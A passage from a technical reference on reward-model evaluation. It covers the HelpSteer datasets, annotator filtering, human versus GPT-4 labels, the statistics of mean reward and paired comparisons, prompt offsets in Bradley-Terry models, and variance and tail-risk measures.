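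Filtering as a whole probably accounts for more than that. Some of the earlier improvement came from clearer guidelines for difficult cases, such as rating helpfulness when the prompt is unclear. But in the same stage, the team kept only the three ratings closest to each other for each answer, and the vendor removed the work of annotators who consistently disagreed with others, so the figures don't separate the effects of these changes. Across all stages, the vendor and the team discarded about half of the annotations.

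Keeping only the three closest ratings would raise agreement even if the annotators were no more careful, and it can change the mean rating considerably. Suppose the first three annotators rate an answer's helpfulness 4, 1 and 0, and two extra annotators rate it 4 and 3. The three closest ratings are 4, 4 and 3, which average 3.67, while all five average 2.4. The dataset would then show near agreement that the answer was excellent, although two of the five annotators found it almost useless.

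### Why verbosity stopped predicting helpfulness

The correlation between verbosity and helpfulness fell from 0.26 in HelpSteer to 0.06 in HelpSteer2. Squaring these values shows that the variance shared by the two ratings fell from about 7% to less than half a percent. *HelpSteer2* interprets this as annotators being less influenced by length, which would make the data safer for training reward models. Its guidelines do discourage rewarding length for its own sake. In one example, a prompt asks for a yes or no, and the answer "No" gets 4 for helpfulness while a full sentence with the same meaning gets 3.

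Differences between the annotators may not fully explain the lower correlation, though. The answers in HelpSteer2 are three times as long on average, and extra detail is more likely to improve a short answer than one that already covers the question. The prompts also changed from document tasks to conversation, and the answers came from several stronger models instead of one weaker one. Any of these changes could have lowered the correlation even if the annotators' preferences had stayed the same.

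The correlation between correctness and helpfulness, by contrast, rose from 0.85 to 0.94. Nearly all of the newer answers were coherent, with an average coherence rating of 3.64 out of 4, so good and bad answers differed mainly in factual accuracy. The correctness and helpfulness ratings are now so close that a reward model gains little from having both.

### Disagreements that are not mistakes

Discarding ratings on which people disagree makes sense if the disagreement comes from carelessness. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, tested whether it does by examining the individual annotations behind HelpSteer2, including those that the final dataset leaves out. Three of the HelpSteer2 authors were part of the team.

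For about 12,000 pairs of answers, each annotator's preference was measured as the difference between their two helpfulness ratings. A pair counted as diverging if annotators preferred different answers and at least one preference was strong, meaning a gap of two points or more. By this definition, 24% of the pairs were diverging. In 15% of all pairs, annotators strongly preferred different answers. Weighted kappa for the preferences was 0.389.

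That figure isn't directly comparable with 0.791, which measures agreement on the rating of a single answer. The difference between two ratings contains the noise in both, so some drop is expected. Even so, a reader who saw only the published 0.791 would hardly guess that annotators disagreed on almost a quarter of the pairs.

Zhang and colleagues then sorted a sample of the diverging pairs by hand, allowing more than one cause for each. In the HelpSteer2 sample, 44% involved a difference in verbosity, 32% a difference in formatting, 22% aesthetic taste and 22% an unclear prompt. Errors in the answers, which some annotators may have missed or taken less seriously than others, contributed to 24%. In one example of an unclear prompt, the user had written only "Pretend you are a postgresql server." One answer described itself as a robust and scalable database server and the other imitated the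 server's command prompt, and the user could have wanted either.

These percentages are rough because the sample was small and the people sorting it agreed only moderately on the causes. They still suggest that filtering removes differences in taste along with careless work. *HelpSteer2* gives this possibility as a reason for tolerating differences of up to two points. The final filter removed only about 10% of the samples, so many of the diverging pairs must still be in the dataset, with their ratings averaged into one.

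Reward models trained on average ratings don't recover the disagreement between annotators. Zhang and colleagues trained a regression reward model on the combined HelpSteer2 ratings and measured the gap between its scores for the two answers in each pair. The average gap was 1.57 points when annotators agreed on a preference, 1.22 when they diverged, and 1.34 when they strongly preferred opposite answers. An evaluator can't tell from a gap of that size whether a change is a clear improvement or one that pleases some people and annoys others. A model trained to predict the whole distribution of ratings was better at identifying the contested pairs, though still far from perfect.

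### HelpSteer3-Preference

The newest of the three datasets drops the five attributes. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) asked annotators to compare two answers directly, on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). The scale has no zero, so annotators had to prefer one answer or mark both as invalid. They also had to explain their choice in a sentence or two. The recorded preference is the rounded average of the three closest judgements, so it can be zero when annotators slightly prefer different answers.

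The dataset contains 40,476 comparisons of answers from 17 models. General prompts make up 46%, and the rest cover science and engineering, code in 14 programming languages, and conversations in 13 natural languages other than English. More than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions took part. Annotators needed a relevant degree for the science prompts, work experience in software engineering for the code prompts, and fluency in the language for the multilingual ones. This fills a gap left by HelpSteer2, which excluded code and languages other than English on the grounds that its annotators couldn't judge them.

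Weighted kappa is 0.890, again after the team dropped outlying judgements and samples with large remaining disagreements. It measures agreement only in the data the team kept, and it is not the probability that two people agree.

Most preferences cluster around −2 and 2 in the general, science and code subsets, which Scale AI managed, but around zero in the multilingual subset, which a company called Translated managed. Wang and colleagues suggest that one vendor may have trained its annotators to give firmer judgements, or that the multilingual prompts were easier and the answers closer in quality. If the first explanation is right, the strength of a recorded preference depends partly on which company collected it.

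### People or GPT-4 as annotators

NVIDIA's researchers argue against GPT-4 labels in all three papers. In 2023, Wang and colleagues wrote that they did not trust GPT-4 as an annotator because its biases were too poorly understood, especially when nobody had checked its labels against human judgement. The published version of UltraFeedback partly addresses that objection by comparing GPT-4 with three students.

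*HelpSteer3-Preference* later made more specific criticisms of GPT-4 as a rater. GPT-4 tends to favour its own answers and those of models trained to write like it. This matters for UltraFeedback because GPT-4 wrote some of the dataset's answers. GPT-4 also picks the better answer in only 86.0% of RewardBench's tasks, well below the best reward models trained on human data, and its mistakes end up in the datasets it labels.

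The 86.0% is weaker evidence than it looks, because it doesn't measure how often GPT-4 mislabels ordinary training data. The same paper also later sets RewardBench aside as a test of leading reward models, partly because GPT-4 helped decide the right answers to some of the benchmark's harder chat questions. That flaw would tend to raise GPT-4's score, so the criticism of GPT-4 may well be correct.

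NVIDIA also objects to training on GPT-4's labels for a legal reason. OpenAI's terms forbid using its models' output to develop competing models, so a company that trains on these labels takes a risk that a university may not worry about. NVIDIA released its own datasets under a licence that permits commercial use, and it removed ChatGPT's replies from the ShareGPT conversations before using them. Avoiding the legal risk is a good reason for a business to choose HelpSteer, but it has no bearing on whose labels are more accurate.

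Cui and colleagues argue for AI labels instead in UltraFeedback. They say human datasets tend to be small or confined to a few tasks because money, time and annotators' knowledge limit what people can label. AI labels cost less, and they should improve as the models doing the labelling improve. UltraFeedback has ratings for about 256,000 answers, twelve times as many as HelpSteer2, and its prompts cover a wider range of tasks than the document work in the first HelpSteer. *HelpSteer2* acknowledges that AI labels are usually cheaper and faster to obtain.

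Cui and colleagues also found evidence that AI labels can predict what people choose. They trained a reward model on UltraFeedback alone and tested it on four datasets labelled by people. The model picked the preferred answer 66.8% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50% and earlier open reward models averaged between 54.5% and 60.1%. Some of that lead may come from its larger base model. Adding human-labelled data raised the average to 71.0%, but this included training data from three of the four test datasets. On the fourth, WebGPT, accuracy rose only from 65.1% to 65.2%. This suggests that the human data mostly taught the model the habits of particular groups of annotators.

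In NVIDIA's own RewardBench comparison in *HelpSteer2*, a 70-billion-parameter model trained on HelpSteer2 scored 88.8%, while ArmoRM, an 8-billion-parameter model whose training data included GPT-4's output, scored 90.8%. The HelpSteer2 model did better on the hard chat questions, at 80.3% against 76.8%. The two models differ in size, method and amount of data, so this comparison also can't isolate the effect of the annotators. A fair test would have people and GPT-4 label the same answers, train the same reward model on each set of labels, and check both against new human judgements.

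If the alignment methods being compared learned from GPT-4's labels, a reward model trained on those labels may share their biases. A reward model trained on HelpSteer's human labels offers a more independent check. However, all the annotators for the first two HelpSteer datasets lived in the United States, and Wang and colleagues warn that ideas of what is helpful may differ elsewhere.

### Which HelpSteer?

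A paper that says it "evaluated on HelpSteer" could mean any of these datasets:

| | HelpSteer (2023) | HelpSteer2 (2024) | HelpSteer3-Preference (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 37,120 rated answers | 21,362 rated answers | 40,476 comparisons |
| Typical prompt | Long task with a reference text | Short chat message | Chat, science, code or multilingual conversation |
| Source of answers | One model | Several models and some people | 17 models |
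| Judgement | Five ratings from 0 to 4 | Five ratings from 0 to 4 | One preference from −3 to 3 |
| Annotators per item | One | Three to five | Three to five |

HelpSteer2-Preference adds direct comparisons between HelpSteer2's answers. Only the datasets with ratings can provide an average human score for an answer. HelpSteer3-Preference is the only HelpSteer dataset that deliberately covers code.

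*Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) found that differences between prompts, rather than among answers to the same prompt, account for 26% of the variation in helpfulness ratings on HelpSteer and close to zero on HelpSteer2. In HelpSteer, some prompts therefore have generally good answers and others generally bad ones. A likely reason is that one model wrote all four answers to each prompt, so a task it couldn't do would produce four poor ones. The two datasets also used different annotators and procedures, and the paper can't separate these causes.

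The choice between HelpSteer and HelpSteer2 also affects reward-model scores. In a test of six reward models, a cut-off was set for each that kept the top 30% of answers on one half of the HelpSteer prompts used. For five of the six, the same cut-off kept between 46% and 60% of the answers in HelpSteer2. A method could therefore seem to have a higher mean reward than another because it was tested on the newer version.

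Even when a paper names the HelpSteer version it used, the task may be unclear. *Steerable Pluralism* (Adams, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses 500 HelpSteer2 prompts to test whether a model can adapt to a particular user's taste. The model receives a target, such as high correctness and low verbosity, and picks which of two existing answers fits it better. The test does not measure mean reward, because the model writes no new answers.

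In *ORBIT*, Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues (2026) used 500 prompts from the 2023 dataset to test a method meant to make answers more helpful, more coherent and less wordy by adjusting a model's internal activations as it writes. They generated new answers with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and had GPT-4o rate them from 0 to 4, following the guidelines written for HelpSteer's human annotators. Average verbosity fell from 2.71 to 2.50 and coherence rose from 3.68 to 3.76, while helpfulness barely changed, from 3.468 to 3.474.

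GPT-4o rated all of these answers, with no human ratings. Its average of 3.47 for the unadjusted model is well above the 2.79 that people gave HelpSteer's original answers. The newer model may write better answers, or GPT-4o may score the same answers higher than people would. Higher scoring would affect the comparison between methods less, because GPT-4o scored them all, but the comparison still depends on GPT-4o applying the guidelines as people would.

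## The case for mean reward and what the number means

The best argument for mean reward is that one reward model scores every method's answers to the same prompts, so any general tendency to score generously largely cancels out in the comparison, as with GPT-4o in the *ORBIT* experiment.

Reward models also save human labor. Comparing four methods on 500 prompts, with four answers per prompt from each method, takes 8,000 scores. People would have to supply 24,000 ratings to evaluate the same answers at HelpSteer2's minimum of three annotators per answer.

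The scores are repeatable. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski rescored answers with three reward models on another type of GPU and at higher numerical precision, the new scores correlated with the old ones at 0.9996 or higher. LLM judges that compare two answers can be far less consistent. When two such judges compared closely matched policies, one gave the same verdict after the answers were swapped on only 22–27% of prompts, and the other on 8–12%. A reward model reads one answer at a time, so answer order can't affect its scores. Its input does need the right format, though. For four of five reward models, leaving out the end-of-answer token sharply reduced the gap between an answer's score with its own prompt and its score with a random prompt.

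Mean reward also reflects the size of the score gap between two answers, while a win rate counts a narrow win and a large one equally. If method A outscores method B by an average of 0.15 points per prompt, and the differences are roughly normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.5, A scores higher on 54% of prompts. With 500 prompts, the average difference is 2.2 standard errors above zero, but the win rate is only 1.8 standard errors above 50%. The win rate would need about 57% more prompts to give equally strong evidence. Mean reward's greater sensitivity is useful only if the size of a score gap reflects how much better an answer is.

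### The estimate and its error

With m prompts and k answers to each, the mean reward of method A is

mean reward = (1/mk) × the sum of r(x, y) over all prompts x and A's answers y

If some prompts have more answers than others, the evaluator should average within each prompt first, so that every prompt counts equally. To compare A with B, one takes the difference d between their average scores on each prompt. The average of these differences is the gap in mean reward, and its standard error is

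standard error = (standard deviation of d across prompts) / √m

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this paired calculation whenever two models answer the same questions. With 500 prompts and a standard deviation of 1.5 in the per-prompt reward differences, the standard error is 0.067 and the 95% interval is the gap in mean reward plus or minus 0.13. A gap of 0.2 would be distinguishable from zero, but a gap of 0.1 would not.

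Pairing helps because some prompts lead to low scores for every method. Suppose each method's scores have a standard deviation of 2 across prompts, and the two methods' scores correlate at 0.72. The differences then have a standard deviation of about 1.5, as above. An evaluator who ignored the pairing and combined the two methods' separate standard errors would get an interval of ±0.25, almost twice as wide as the paired one.

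Several answers to one prompt share whatever is peculiar to that prompt, so they are not independent observations. If A is good at limericks, four limericks on one subject are mostly repeated evidence of the same strength. In the example, the variance of the differences is 1.5², or 2.25. Suppose 0.75 of this comes from real variation in A's advantage between prompts and 1.5 from chance variation in the answers each method gives to the same prompt. Sampling four answers per prompt from each method divides the second part by four but leaves the first unchanged, which gives a total variance of 1.125 and an interval of ±0.09.

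An evaluator who treated the 2,000 differences as independent would get ±0.07, which is the interval for 2,000 different prompts, but the evaluator used only 500. The documentation of *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, warns against the same mistake. The error can be much larger with other kinds of related data. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the naive one.

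New prompts therefore improve precision more than extra answers do, but a dataset can run out of them, and HelpSteer2's validation set has only 519. Extra answers are still worthwhile when most of the noise comes from randomness in the answers. Wang (2025) found in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that this is usually true of paired comparisons on benchmarks with right and wrong answers. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, pairing and averaging together reduced the smallest detectable difference from 11 percentage points to between 2 and 4. Reward scores may behave somewhat differently.

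Comparing more methods raises the chance of a false positive. Four methods make six pairs, and testing each pair on three datasets makes 18 comparisons. At the usual 5% threshold, about one of these would look significant by chance even if all the methods were equally good. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the paired analysis to several models, and *evalci* can test every pair with a stricter threshold that accounts for the number of tests.

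The interval also applies only to this reward model and these trained policies. Retraining the same method with another random seed, or scoring the answers with another reward model, could change the gap by more than 0.13.

### The offset that preference training leaves free

Bradley-Terry training uses only the difference between two answers' scores, which leaves part of each score undetermined. Take any function f that depends on the prompt alone, and define a new reward r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + f(x). For answers a and b to the same prompt,

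r′(x, a) − r′(x, b) = r(x, a) + f(x) − r(x, b) − f(x) = r(x, a) − r(x, b)

The two reward functions predict the same preferences and have the same training loss, so we can't tell from ordinary preference pairs which one is right. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, call such reward functions equivalent and describe the ambiguity as well known. They show that both functions lead to the same best policy under the objective that PPO and DPO share. The offset adds the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt, so it changes the mean reward but not how the answers compare.

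In this constructed example, two methods each answer two prompts. The offset f adds 3 to every score on the first prompt and subtracts 1 from every score on the second.

| | Method A | Method B | Gap | Predicted preference for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1, original | 2 | 1 | 1 | 73% |
| Prompt 2, original | 5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 62% |
| **Mean, original** | **3.5** | **2.75** | **0.75** | |
| Prompt 1, with offset | 5 | 4 | 1 | 73% |
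| Prompt 2, with offset | 4 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 62% |
| **Mean, with offset** | **4.5** | **3.75** | **0.75** | |

Both means rise by one point although no answer has changed. A's answer to the second prompt scored higher than its answer to the first, and the offset reverses that order. The gap between the methods stays at 0.75, so the offset doesn't affect a comparison of two methods on the same prompts.

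The comparison is no longer reliable if the methods answer different prompts. If A had answered only the first prompt and B only the second, B would lead by 2.5 points on the original scores, but A would lead by 1.5 with the offset. This can happen by accident when one method fails to generate some answers or an evaluator filters out some of its answers. Dropping the affected prompts for every method fixes the problem.

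Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested how much unequal prompts can matter. In each of 20 random assignments, they gave five policies different subsets of HelpSteer2's prompts and compared the policies' ranking by mean reward with their ranking on the full set. The ranking never changed for four of the twelve reward models, but it changed in 12 of the 20 assignments for the most affected model. Offsets may not be the main cause, because each policy also had fewer prompts, and subtracting an estimate of each prompt's usual score didn't clearly improve the rankings.

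A reward model may score one kind of prompt higher than another, so a mean of 1.8 on UltraFeedback and 0.9 on HelpSteer doesn't show that a method does better on UltraFeedback. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski split HelpSteer2's single-turn prompts by length, all 17 models they tested gave lower average scores to answers to the longer prompts, by up to 0.39 standard deviations. Human helpfulness ratings barely differed between the halves.

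Means from different reward models are even less comparable, since both their offsets and their units can differ. It is more reasonable to compare the gap between A and B on UltraFeedback with the gap on HelpSteer, as long as the same reward model scored both datasets. The offsets cancel within each gap, and both gaps are in the same unit.

### Whether regression reward models avoid the problem

*HelpSteer2* raises the same objection to Bradley-Terry models and presents regression as the solution. It argues that if the scores come from a regression model, an answer that scores 4 on one prompt is better than an answer that scores 2 on another.

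In theory, training a reward model on ratings determines the general level of its scores, at least on prompts like those in the training data. Suppose people rated two answers to a prompt 0 and 1, and a reward model predicts both ratings exactly. Adding 3 to both predictions leaves the Bradley-Terry loss unchanged but raises the squared error of each from 0 to 9.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also found that regression models were better at picking helpful answers across prompts. They trained small Qwen3 models as regression and Bradley-Terry reward models on the same HelpSteer2 pairs, then used each to pick the top 30% of answers from a pool covering many HelpSteer prompts. The regression models' picks had an average human helpfulness rating of 3.22 out of 4, compared with 3.04 for the Bradley-Terry models' picks and 2.83 for a random selection. The two types were about equally good at ranking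 answers to the same prompt, with accuracies of 68.1% and 66.8%. When the average ratings were shuffled between prompts before training, the regression models' picks fell to 3.14, so learning the right level for each prompt explains some of the advantage, but not all of it.

HelpSteer2 makes a stronger claim than this, which publicly released regression models (reward models trained on ratings) don't fully support. Differences between prompts account for almost none of the variation in HelpSteer2's human ratings, but for 34%, 51% and 57% of the variation in three of these models' scores on the same dataset. The figures for three Bradley-Terry models are similar, at 45%, 53% and 64%. Much of the variation between prompts in the regression models' scores therefore seems not to reflect differences in the human ratings.

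The human figure may be somewhat too low, because annotators rated a prompt's two answers in sequence, which could have encouraged them to rate the answers further apart. On the original HelpSteer, allowing for the noise in a single person's ratings raises the human share from 26% to between 32% and 55%. The three rating-trained models range from 45% to 58%, so the mismatch on HelpSteer could be small.

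Bradley-Terry offsets don't seem to be arbitrary in practice either. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski subtracted the average score of twelve other answers to the same prompt from each answer's score, which removes any offset. Each model then selected worse answers, by 0.15 to 0.33 points for the Bradley-Terry models and 0.07 to 0.15 for those trained on ratings. If the offsets had been mostly noise, removing them should have helped. The training loss doesn't constrain the offset, but the network still computes one from the text, and it apparently reflects how good the answers to a prompt tend to be.

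That information is useful for filtering a dataset, but it cancels out when methods are compared on the same prompts. It can also make a reward model look better than it is. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) warns that a judge can agree well with the correct scores overall because both are lower on hard prompts, even if the judge is poor at choosing between answers to the same prompt. A reward model's high overall correlation with human ratings is therefore weak evidence that a gap in mean reward reflects a real difference between methods.

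NVIDIA later became more cautious. The model card for its *Llama 3.1 Nemotron 70B Reward*, which combines Bradley-Terry and regression training, warns users not to compare scores across prompts. *WildReward* (2026) applies another form of regression to signs of user satisfaction in real conversations, and reports more consistent scores across prompts. In Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's selection test, though, WildReward's picks had an average rating of 3.24, within the range of the six other released reward models.

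Sun and colleagues suggest comparing answers to different prompts during training. The loss then depends on the difference between the two prompts' offsets, so training can correct the offsets up to a single constant shared by all prompts. They also show that, if scores are normally distributed, answers to different prompts tend to differ more in quality than answers to the same prompt, which should make them easier to label. But it is unclear how an annotator should compare a good recipe with a mediocre proof.

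A mean score from a regression model can reasonably serve as a rough predicted rating on prompts similar to the model's training data. It is too rough to show that a method performs better on one dataset than on another.

### Standardised scores and percentages

Standardising a score means subtracting a mean μ and dividing by a standard deviation σ:

standardised score = (r − μ) / σ

*HelpSteer2* standardised rewards this way during PPO training, taking μ and σ from the scores of the dataset's own answers. An evaluation must use the same μ and σ for every method, because subtracting each method's own mean would give every method a standardised mean of zero.

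Standardising keeps the reward model with the largest numbers from dominating an average across several models. It does not remove prompt offsets, since it subtracts the same μ from every score, and the offsets also affect σ. If the four original scores in the constructed example are the reference set, their standard deviation is 1.67, so the gap of 0.75 is 0.45 standard deviations. With the offset, the standard deviation falls to 0.54 and the same gap becomes 1.38 standard deviations. The improvement appears to triple although every predicted preference is the same. Dividing by the typical spread among answers to the same prompt avoids this.

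Percentage gains are worse, because they depend on where zero is. In the example, A's mean is 27% higher than B's on the original scores and 20% higher with the offset. Subtracting 2.7 from every original score changes the means to 0.8 and 0.05, which makes the gain 1,500%. Subtracting 3 makes B's mean negative, so the percentage no longer makes sense. Many researchers choose the zero purely for convenience. Rafailov and colleagues mention that earlier work shifted rewards to average zero over the dataset.

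Zero has a clearer meaning on a rating scale than in reward-model scores, but a percentage still depends on how the scale is numbered. A rise from 3.0 to 3.3 is a 10% gain on HelpSteer's scale of 0 to 4. If the same five ratings were numbered 1 to 5, the rise would be from 4.0 to 4.3, or 7.5%. The gap is 0.3 on both scales, so it is better to report the gap and its interval.

With a plain Bradley-Terry model, an evaluator can also convert a score gap into a predicted preference. A gap of 0.75 on one prompt corresponds to a 68% chance that a judge prefers A's answer. The conversion works only if the model's probabilities are accurate and nobody has rescaled its scores.

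### Large gaps and extreme scores

Zhang and colleagues' results for HelpSteer2 give only weak evidence that the size of a gap is meaningful. Malik and colleagues tested this more directly in *RewardBench 2*, with 102 questions that have several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. To do well, a model must score every correct answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong must be larger than the spread among the correct answers. The leading models scored between 67 and 91 out of 100.

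The exact size of a very large gap is much less reliable. A gap of 5 gives a predicted preference of 99.3%, and a gap of 10 gives 99.995%. Preference labels are too noisy to distinguish these two probabilities, so training does little to make the difference between the gaps accurate. The second gap still counts twice as much as the first in the mean.

Suppose A scores 0.1 points higher than B on 490 of 500 prompts, but on the other ten its answers become repetitive and score 10 points lower. A's mean is then 0.10 below B's, even though A wins on 98% of prompts. If the reward model had scored those ten answers only 5 points lower, the two means would be almost equal. The ranking therefore depends on how severely the reward model penalizes ten failures. The 95% interval for the difference in means, about -0.10 ± 0.12, includes zero, and even that interval is unreliable when so few prompts account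 for nearly all the variance.

A measure that ignored the ten failures would also mislead, because broken answers matter to the users who get them. Reporting the median gap, which is 0.1 in A's favour, beside the mean would show that something unusual is happening. The evaluator could then read the ten answers in a few minutes. Regression models are less prone to this problem because their training targets lie within a fixed range, such as 0 to 4. They still treat the step from 0 to 1 as equal to the step from 3 to 4, though annotators may not have used the scale that way.

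## Reward variance: what it measures and whether lower is better

A mean reward of 3 can come from answers that all score 3 or from an even mix of 1s and 5s. Papers often report the variance of the scores beside the mean to tell such cases apart, usually treating lower variance as better. However, several different quantities are called "reward variance", and lower is not necessarily better for all of them.

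### Answers, prompts and training runs

The variance in a results table may be the within-prompt or between-prompt variance described earlier, or a third quantity, the variance between training runs:

| Quantity | What varies | What the evaluator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Within-prompt variance | The scores of one policy's answers to the same prompt | Several answers per prompt |
| Between-prompt variance | The average score from one prompt to another | Many prompts |
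| Training-run variance | The mean reward of models trained by the same method with different random seeds | Several trained models |

Within-prompt and between-prompt variance add up to the variance of all the scores pooled together. This is the law of total variance:

total variance = average within-prompt variance + variance of the prompt means

Here is a constructed example with two prompts and four answers to each.

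| | Scores | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 1, 1, 3, 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Prompt 2 | 4, 4, 6, 6 | 5 | 1 |
| All eight answers | | 3.5 | 3.25 |

The within-prompt variance is 1. The prompt means, 2 and 5, each lie 1.5 from the overall mean, so the between-prompt variance is 1.5², or 2.25, and the total is 3.25.

Adding 3 to every score on prompt 1 changes no predicted preference, because Bradley-Terry training does not determine a constant offset for each prompt. But it gives both prompts the scores 4, 4, 6 and 6, so the between-prompt variance becomes zero and the total variance falls from 3.25 to 1. A paper that reported total variance would show a 69% reduction even though the answers had not changed.

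With a Bradley-Terry reward model, then, only within-prompt variance is safe to interpret. This matters in practice because much of the variation in Bradley-Terry scores on HelpSteer2 lies between prompts. To check whether a method neglects certain prompts, an evaluator can measure how much its lead over another method varies from prompt to prompt, because each prompt's offset cancels in that difference.

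Measuring within-prompt variance takes at least two answers per prompt. Dividing the sum of squared deviations by the number of answers, k, underestimates the variance on average, by half with two answers and by an eighth with eight. Dividing by k − 1 corrects this. Without the correction, a method sampled twice per prompt would look much steadier than one sampled eight times, even if their true variances were equal.

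Temperature also affects where the noise comes from. Wang's study of evaluation noise, which uses the same decomposition, compared pairs of models on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. At a temperature of 0.2 most of the noise came from differences between questions, while at 0.8 most came from differences among answers to the same question. The total was similar at both temperatures, so this change couldn't be seen from the total alone.

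Variance between training runs is separate from this sum. Using more prompts does not reduce its effect, because a training seed affects the answers to every prompt at once. The randomness in sampling an answer acts on each prompt separately, so it averages out over a large test set. In the earlier example with 500 prompts, the gap between two methods had a 95% interval of ±0.13. If each method's mean reward also varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the evaluator trains each method once, the interval widens to ±0.31.

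Differences between training runs can be as large as the effect under study. In one experiment, Razin and colleagues trained the same Llama model with four reward models. The average gains were between 0.274 and 0.290, while the standard deviation across three runs was as high as 0.029. Low variance between training runs is desirable because most people who use a method will train with it only once or twice.

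Some papers also use "variance" for disagreement among reward models. *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024) scored the same answers with ten reward models trained under identical conditions. On a scale of 1 to 20, the median variance of a preferred answer's score ranged from 3.81 on chat prompts to 5.14 on safety prompts, a standard deviation of about two points. Subtracting the rejected answer's score removes each reward model's offset, and the average variance of that difference ranged from 2.37 on chat to 0.09 on reasoning. This variance measures uncertainty in the reward models' scores, so it can be high even for a policy that always gives the same answer.

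### Steadier answers at the same mean

The argument for low within-prompt variance is that a user normally sees one answer, not the average of many. Suppose two methods have normally distributed rewards with a mean of 3 on a prompt, and answers that score below 2 are unacceptable. The method with a standard deviation of 1 would give an unacceptable answer about 16% of the time, compared with about 2% for the method with a standard deviation of 0.5.

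An average can completely hide this kind of unsteadiness. A model that answers 97% of questions correctly might always fail the same 3%, or it might have a 3% chance of failing any question each time someone asks it. The mean is 0.97 and the total variance is 0.029 in both cases, because the mean determines the variance when every score is 0 or 1. All of that variance is between questions in the first case, and between repeated answers to the same question in the second. A user can learn to avoid questions that a model always gets wrong. With random failures, a task that needs ten correct answers in a row would go wrong about 26% of the time, and nobody could predict at which step.

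*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested how consistently current models answer 544 questions that are easy for people, grouped in families of four close variants. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants. The same five scored 100% when one success in several tries was enough, so they failed because they were inconsistent, not because they lacked the ability.

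Across all 18 models, the gap between the lenient and the strict score ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had already failed, so these gaps are probably larger than on ordinary prompts. They measured correctness, and a reward model's scores might not reflect some of these lapses, for instance if a fluent wrong answer scores nearly the same as a right one.

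Low variance only counts in a method's favour if the means are about equal. A method with a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1 has 2% of its answers below 2, the same as the steady method with a mean of 3, but most of its answers are better.

### When variance penalises good answers

A score far above the mean raises variance as much as a score equally far below it. Suppose one method's four answers to a prompt score 2, 2, 2 and 2, and another's score 2, 2, 2 and 10. The second method matches the first on three answers and does much better on the fourth, but its variance is 12, compared with 0 for the first.

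*Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues, 2023) compares scores using stochastic dominance, a tool from finance. One method's scores have first-order dominance over another's if, at every threshold, the share of scores at or below it is no larger. Anyone who prefers higher scores should then choose that method. Second-order dominance is a weaker condition. It requires the average of the worst 1% of scores to be at least as high as the other method's, and likewise for the worst 2%, and so on up to the average of all scores. Anyone who prefers higher scores and dislikes risk should choose a method that meets this condition.

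A measure that combines the mean with a penalty for risk should be consistent with these orderings. The mean minus the average shortfall is, but the usual choice, the mean minus the standard deviation, is not. A score's shortfall is the amount by which it falls below the mean, or zero if it is above the mean.

| | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2, 2, 2, 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2 | 4 |
| Variance | 0 | 12 |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 2 | 0.54 |
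| Mean minus average shortfall | 2 | 2.5 |
| Lowest score | 2 | 2 |

The score of 10 might be a reward-model error, in which case the mean is wrong too. Reading the answer is the way to check.

If the worry is bad answers, it makes more sense to measure the bad answers directly. Two measures are common, both defined for a chosen fraction α of the scores, such as a tenth:

- The low percentile, known in finance as value at risk, is the smallest score z such that at least a fraction α of answers score z or less.
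- The tail mean, or conditional value at risk, is the average of the scores at or below that percentile. At α = 1 it is the ordinary mean.

The low percentile does not reflect how bad the answers below it are. Suppose methods A and B each give 100 answers. A's worst ten all score 1, while five of B's worst ten score 1 and the other five score −9. The tenth percentile is 1 for both, but the tail mean, the average of those ten scores, is 1 for A and −4 for B.

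The tail mean is usually the better summary for this reason, but it depends more heavily on the reward model's extreme scores, which are unreliable. If B's five worst answers are all broken, it hardly matters whether they score −9 or −4, yet that difference changes the tail mean by 2.5 points and leaves the low percentile unchanged.

The result also depends on whether the evaluator takes the tail within each prompt or across all answers. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calculates the tail mean for each prompt and then averages over prompts. This suits Bradley-Terry scores because prompt offsets cancel when methods are compared, whereas pooling all the answers first would let the offsets affect the comparison. In the two-prompt example, the worst quarter of the eight original scores consists of two answers to prompt 1, only because that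 prompt's scores are generally lower.

The drawback is that estimating the mean of the worst tenth of scores takes at least ten answers per prompt, and with exactly ten, the estimate is just the lowest score. An evaluator with only four answers per prompt can instead average the lowest score from each prompt. For the grid at the start of this reference, that average is 0.28, compared with an overall mean of 0.51 and a best-of-4 mean of 0.76. It needs no more answers than best-of-4, and papers could report it much more often.

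Liu and colleagues train with the tail mean. They observe that a limit on average harm still lets a policy offset rare harmful answers with very safe ones. *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) had already trained policies on the average of the worst outcomes instead of the mean reward, with a fixed α. Liu and colleagues train one policy that takes α as an input, so a service giving medical advice could choose a stricter setting than one for creative writing.

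The choice of measure can change a ranking. Nitsure and colleagues combined eight automatic metrics on 5,000 samples and ranked a group of language models by several criteria. Flan-T5, an older Google model, ranked near last under every ordering based on stochastic dominance but sixth by mean win rate.

### Steady or merely repetitive

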